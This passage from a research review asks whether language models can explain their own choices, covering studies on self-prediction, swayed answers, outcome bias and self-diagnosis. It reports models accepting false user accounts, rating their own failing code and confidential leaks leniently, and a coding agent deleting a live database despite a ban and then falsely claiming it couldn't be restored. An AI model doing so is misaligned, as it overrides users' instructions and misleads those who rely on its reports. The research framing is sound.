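Wu then had 15 language models choose one answer from each of 200 pairs and give reasons. In the next message, the user calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

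The earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation, so a model could detect the error by reading them. In another version, Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, with no reasons. Four of them then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six stayed near perfect in both versions.

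Wu concludes that some models detect a false account by matching it against the reasons they wrote. That may be true, but the letter was still in view, so DeepSeek-R1 had all the text it needed to know which answer it had picked. It may have treated the user's statement as more reliable than a bare letter, or it may have preferred not to contradict the user. Wu's results show how readily models give way. When the user described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. (This is the median of 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the comparison for the other two.)

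Wu also removed the chain of thought of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In the version without reasons, the model's later reply therefore couldn't draw on the thinking that had led to the letter. Anyone explaining a choice from only a single letter would have to invent reasons, whichever letter it was.

Whether a model accepts or rejects the false account therefore doesn't settle whether it has introspective access. Rejecting it doesn't require such access, because a stranger reading the conversation could also have corrected the user.

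### Reporting decision weights that researchers chose

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, including the Adam Morris who led the study of homes and films, chose decision weights for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and tested whether the models could report them:

1. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats. For each character, they picked random weights for five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.
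2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.
3. They had the models make new choices as each character, and estimated the weights the models were now using. These had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice.

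The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at 0.54 and 0.50. The untrained models' reports showed almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have read their own choices, which were in other conversations.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences nobody had set, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. These figures are impressive because even a model that reported exactly the intended weights would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87 in the main test.

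Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. A model trained to choose as Macbeth would might also have learned, as a fact, that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it could report this without drawing on the process that makes its choices. The study also had no outside observer to compare the models with. Another model that learned from the same 50 training choices might have reported the weights just as well, because those choices contain a good deal of information about them. For the new characters, an outsider could guess what each would like.

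The models were also describing a decision they were imagining at the time, which is easier than explaining one from an earlier conversation. The study is good evidence that models can state accurate weights and that practice helps, but it provides little evidence about where the accuracy comes from.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained a second model, as an outside observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models could draw only on their training examples, the first should have had no consistent advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

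On new kinds of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time, so the advantage in self-prediction wasn't just due to one model being better at prediction. More training examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama to only 35.2%.

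In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts features of its own output by simulating itself. It silently works out what it would write, then reads off the feature, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's protagonist. Self-simulation would give a model privileged knowledge of what it would say, but not of why it would say it.

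*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may be bad at predicting each other. Lindsey describes related work which found that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself. Binder's test of changed behaviour partly answers the objection, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. But the test doesn't rule out that the same training separately changed both the model's behaviour and its predictions.

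The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict what would change their answers. This task is closer to explanation than predicting a second character is, because naming a cause implies such a prediction. When Binder and colleagues asked whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on examples made each much better at predicting how changes to a request would affect its own response, but the other model predicted those effects equally well after the same training. The paper notes, however, that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues did find privileged access in a test with hints.

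*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show various kinds of behaviour. When models read records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with how they actually behaved. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted those models' behaviour from the same records, the correlation was 0.28. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. A user asking about a model's general tendencies might therefore get a more accurate answer by showing its record to a different model.

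The evidence that models' explanations draw on their own internal processes is harder to dismiss when it concerns particular answers or internal features. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations could have come from hidden reasoning available only to the model's own explanation, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own internal features, and trained Qwen3-8B to describe Llama's. With less than 1% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final score, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. Llama's final scores were also higher.

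A model seems to have an advantage in reading its own activations, perhaps because it already uses them. If Llama can correctly describe a feature as responding to salaries, that could help a researcher look for the cause of its advice to Ruth. The researcher would still have to suppress the feature and check whether the advice changed.

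## Language models that know their earlier answer or its outcome

Ruth knows both that she chose the small firm and that it folded, and either fact could distort her explanation of why she took the job. The same two kinds of knowledge could influence a model when a user complains, "You told me to take this job and the firm went bust. Why?" Researchers have to vary one at a time to learn the effect of each. Most of their experiments measure whether a model keeps its answer or how it rates an action, and only a few collect explanations.

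### Keeping an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. They either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". In some versions, they also gave Gemma the opinion and stated accuracy of a fictitious second model.

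Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden, averaged across quite different situations.

| Second model's opinion | Changes, first answer hidden | Changes, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Agreed | Almost none | None |
| Not given | About 12% | None |

(The 12% is calculated from the other figures.) The bottom row isolates the effect of seeing the earlier answer, but it doesn't prove bias. A model that can't see its first answer is answering the question afresh, and if it gave one option a 90% chance each time, its two answers would differ 18% of the time even though the probabilities hadn't changed. The model's confidence is better evidence of bias. Seeing the first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no information the model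 couldn't have worked out again.

The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma had been treating the visible answer as evidence, one would expect another model's answer to have more effect than its own, because the other model might have information that Gemma lacked. But the researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and they gave no such warning about its own answer. The warning might explain some of the result.

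Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for why Gemma changed its answers less often when it could see them. When they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. The effect persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were listed in the conversation, so it wasn't caused by visible text outweighing knowledge from training. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when the answers were visible, by 15 to 25 percentage points. All of these models are now old.

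The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias. In people, that term refers to errors of memory, but Gemma could see its earlier choice and did not have to remember it.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer, and hears a source that is right 70% of the time disagree, should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

sure, a drop of 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example that would be a drop of 43 points, enough to make it switch. Agreement moved it by only about 10% more than it should have. A user who complains about a visible answer is therefore pushing the model in two directions, towards defending the answer because it is the model's own and towards dropping it because someone objects. Most of the models in Wu's experiment with swapped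 choices gave in when a user urged them to reconsider.

### Rating one's own work

Programmers often ask a coding agent to check code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate work more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. Ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, rated code for correctness or risk, and rated actions such as forwarding a confidential email. The same code or action appeared either in a user's message at the start of a new conversation or as something the model had just produced, so any difference in ratings couldn't come from the quality of the work.

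In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs, and researchers ran each project's own tests to see which worked. When GPT-5 rated its fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the fix appeared as GPT-5's previous reply, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Its ratings rose mainly for the fixes that failed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes presented as Claude's own, the figure stayed at 99%, which suggests that the leniency depended on having actually written the code.

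Some of the other effects were large. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. They tested such statements on code in a user's message, where there was no leniency to remove, so their result need not conflict with the Gemma experiment, in which one message about who had answered removed the whole effect.

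Presenting work the models hadn't produced as their own still lowered some of their risk ratings for computer use, but it made seven of the ten models harsher on average when they rated the harmfulness of essays. Their leniency therefore doesn't extend to everything presented as their own.

A model that misread a bug while writing a fix may still be relying on that misreading when it rates the fix a moment later, without anything like pride being involved. In a new conversation, it reads the problem afresh. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if the explanation is right, a model asked why its fix should work would sincerely repeat its original mistake.

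### When the later facts are evidence

Suppose a patient arrives on Monday with chest pain, and a scan on Wednesday shows a blood clot. A model should use the scan to say what was wrong with her, but not to judge how likely a clot looked on Monday. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Matsuura and colleagues found this sort of error in 2026, when models' judgments shifted after they saw a patient's complete timeline.

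A change in a model's judgment after it sees later records doesn't by itself show bias, because those records contain real information. Hindsight can also affect how a case is described, because someone who writes a summary after the diagnosis knows which symptoms turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines hindsight in the simulators and cases that researchers use to test clinical agents.

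To test for bias, a researcher can cut the record off at Monday and ask a model for its estimate in a new conversation. She can then give the same model the full record, ask it what the risk looked like on Monday, and compare the two answers. The first answer is the forecast that Ruth's friend can get only from an old message. Counting how often a model cites the scan would be a poor substitute. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) points out that such a count gives only a lower bound on how often a model relies on later evidence, because a model can use that evidence without mentioning it.

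Cutting off the record at an earlier date hides the outcome only if the model didn't learn it in training. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues told models to reason as of an earlier date on tasks such as stock prediction, but the models often used later knowledge. This is a smaller problem for a patient's scan than for a famous company's share price, because the patient's outcome is less likely to be in the training data.

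### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents write down lessons from each task and read them before later ones. Such a lesson is often a post-hoc explanation of how a task went, and if the result was due to chance, the lesson can pass that chance on to the next decision. Nakayashiki tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks:

1. Each task had two tools and a log of how often each had worked. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240.
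2. A scripted agent read the log and used one of the tools. The experiment assigned a success or a temporary failure.
3. A model wrote a lesson from that run. It followed a published instruction which, after a failure, asks the model to think about why the attempt failed and how to prevent that.
4. In a new conversation, the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then chose a tool for the next run.

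In the task with 240 runs of each tool, the better tool succeeded 87.5% of the time and the other 60.4%. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 87.1%. Yet after the better tool failed by chance, models that were told about the failure and read a lesson written from it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that were told about the failure but read an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success did so 0.4% of the time. Models that read the lesson from the failure but were told that the previous run had succeeded did so only 0.2% of the time. So neither the news of the failure nor the lesson was enough on its own to change their choice.

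Lucky successes did much less harm. When the worse tool had worked by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with an irrelevant note.

The models varied widely around this average. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one lesson that a tool with this record should fail about once in eight runs, so one failure didn't show that the choice was wrong.

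Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that note, a model could have suspected that the tool was still broken, although it was told in its instructions that both tools were working that day.

The lessons were not always wrong. In one example, Qwen sensibly wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. This doesn't imply that the first choice was bad. But when Qwen read the lesson before the next run, it started with the worse tool and gave the lesson as its reason. Its mistake here was applying advice to the wrong situation, though the result looks like outcome bias.

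The instruction for writing lessons also seems to matter. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and models then chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, which let the writer say that nothing needed to change, lowered the figure to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. All the failures were temporary, so the experiment can't show whether these instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

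The design is strong because Nakayashiki published the plan before the main run. But language models did most of the work, including the analysis code and the reviews, and no outside person has assessed the study. It also had no comparison note that recorded the failure without drawing a lesson from it, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the advice and how much from reading about the failure twice.

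### Explaining a mistake once the answer is known

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked models to explain their errors. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a joke about hockey tickets. Six models matched the answers to the ages and reported their confidence. Lee then gave them the correct ages and asked what had led to their original matches.

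| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions without hints about the source of the texts, while the last column also includes sessions with hints. DeepSeek V4 criticized itself most but was the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgment.

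Differences in accuracy could explain some of this pattern, because a model that makes more mistakes has more occasions to apologize. The difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4o looks more like one of style, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

DeepSeek's explanations may still have been true. It attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, so it may well have assumed that formal writing comes from older people. But anyone who had seen the mistake and the correct ages could have offered that explanation. The repeated mistakes also don't show that the model failed to learn from its diagnosis, because each session was separate and it never got a second try after the reveal. The study used only three texts, and Lee didn't test how well people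 do at the same task.

A better test would use Fischhoff's method and give some of the models false ages. If a model that had matched the answers correctly then attributed its matches to stereotyping just as readily, that explanation would be a response to being told it was wrong. Lee's models also gave a brief reason with each original match, so a researcher could check whether revealing the ages changed their explanations.

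### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on social media that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. It also told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it.

Restoring the data proved the second claim false. The first is harder to check. A log of an agent's commands can show that it deleted the data, that the ban came earlier, and whether its queries had returned nothing. It can't show that the empty results caused the deletion, let alone that the agent panicked. To test the explanation, an investigator would have to restart the agent many times in a copy of the system, from the moment before the deletion, and replace the empty results with normal ones. If the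 agent deleted the database just as often as it did with the empty results, they weren't the cause.

A human engineer might also say "I panicked" after such a mistake, and the agent said it to an angry customer when the extent of the damage was already clear. The agent could have taken the explanation from the way people talk about accidents, or from the accusation in the question. If a different model gave the same account from the same log, the explanation would not be evidence of introspective access, though it could still be true.

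### Separating the possible mechanisms

In all these cases, a model behaves somewhat like a person who defends a choice or changes their account of it after learning that it turned out badly. The model may have learned from human writing how people explain themselves, it may be following a cue in the question, or it may be treating the outcome as legitimate evidence. Experiments need a separate control for each possibility.

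Suppose a model recommends the small firm to Ruth only because that offer came first, which a researcher has confirmed by reversing the order. She makes many copies of the conversation and continues them in different ways. In some, the recommendation remains the model's own reply, and in others the user quotes it as another model's. The user then reports that the firm prospered, reports that it folded, or gives no news. Each conversation ends by asking whether the order of the offers affected the recommendation. These are invented results for the share of models that correctly say yes:

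| Source of the recommendation | No news | Firm prospered | Firm folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Quoted as another model's | 40% | 40% | 60% |

When models have not been told the outcome (first column), they admit the influence of the order 10 points less often if the recommendation is their own. Being told of a bad outcome raises the admission rate by 20 points when the recommendation is not their own (bottom row) and by 30 points when it is.

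That increase can't be a reasonable response to evidence if the researcher chose the news at random and told the model so, because random news is not evidence of what caused the recommendation. To test for cues, she would change the wording but not the news, for example by asking "What affected the recommendation?" instead of "Why did you get this wrong?" Nakayashiki's revised instructions are a control of this kind.

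It is harder to rule out that the models are copying human habits. People excuse themselves more than they excuse others, so a model that imitated them would also treat its own advice differently, and the two rows of the table would differ. The most informative control would be to repeat the experiment with recommendations that stay the same when the researcher reverses the offers, while keeping everything the user says afterwards unchanged. If 60% of models still blamed the order of the offers after hearing that the firm had folded, their answers would be no more accurate than if they confessed out of habit. If far fewer did, their explanations would depend at least partly on what had really determined the recommendation, though showing that they had introspective access to it would still require an observer control.
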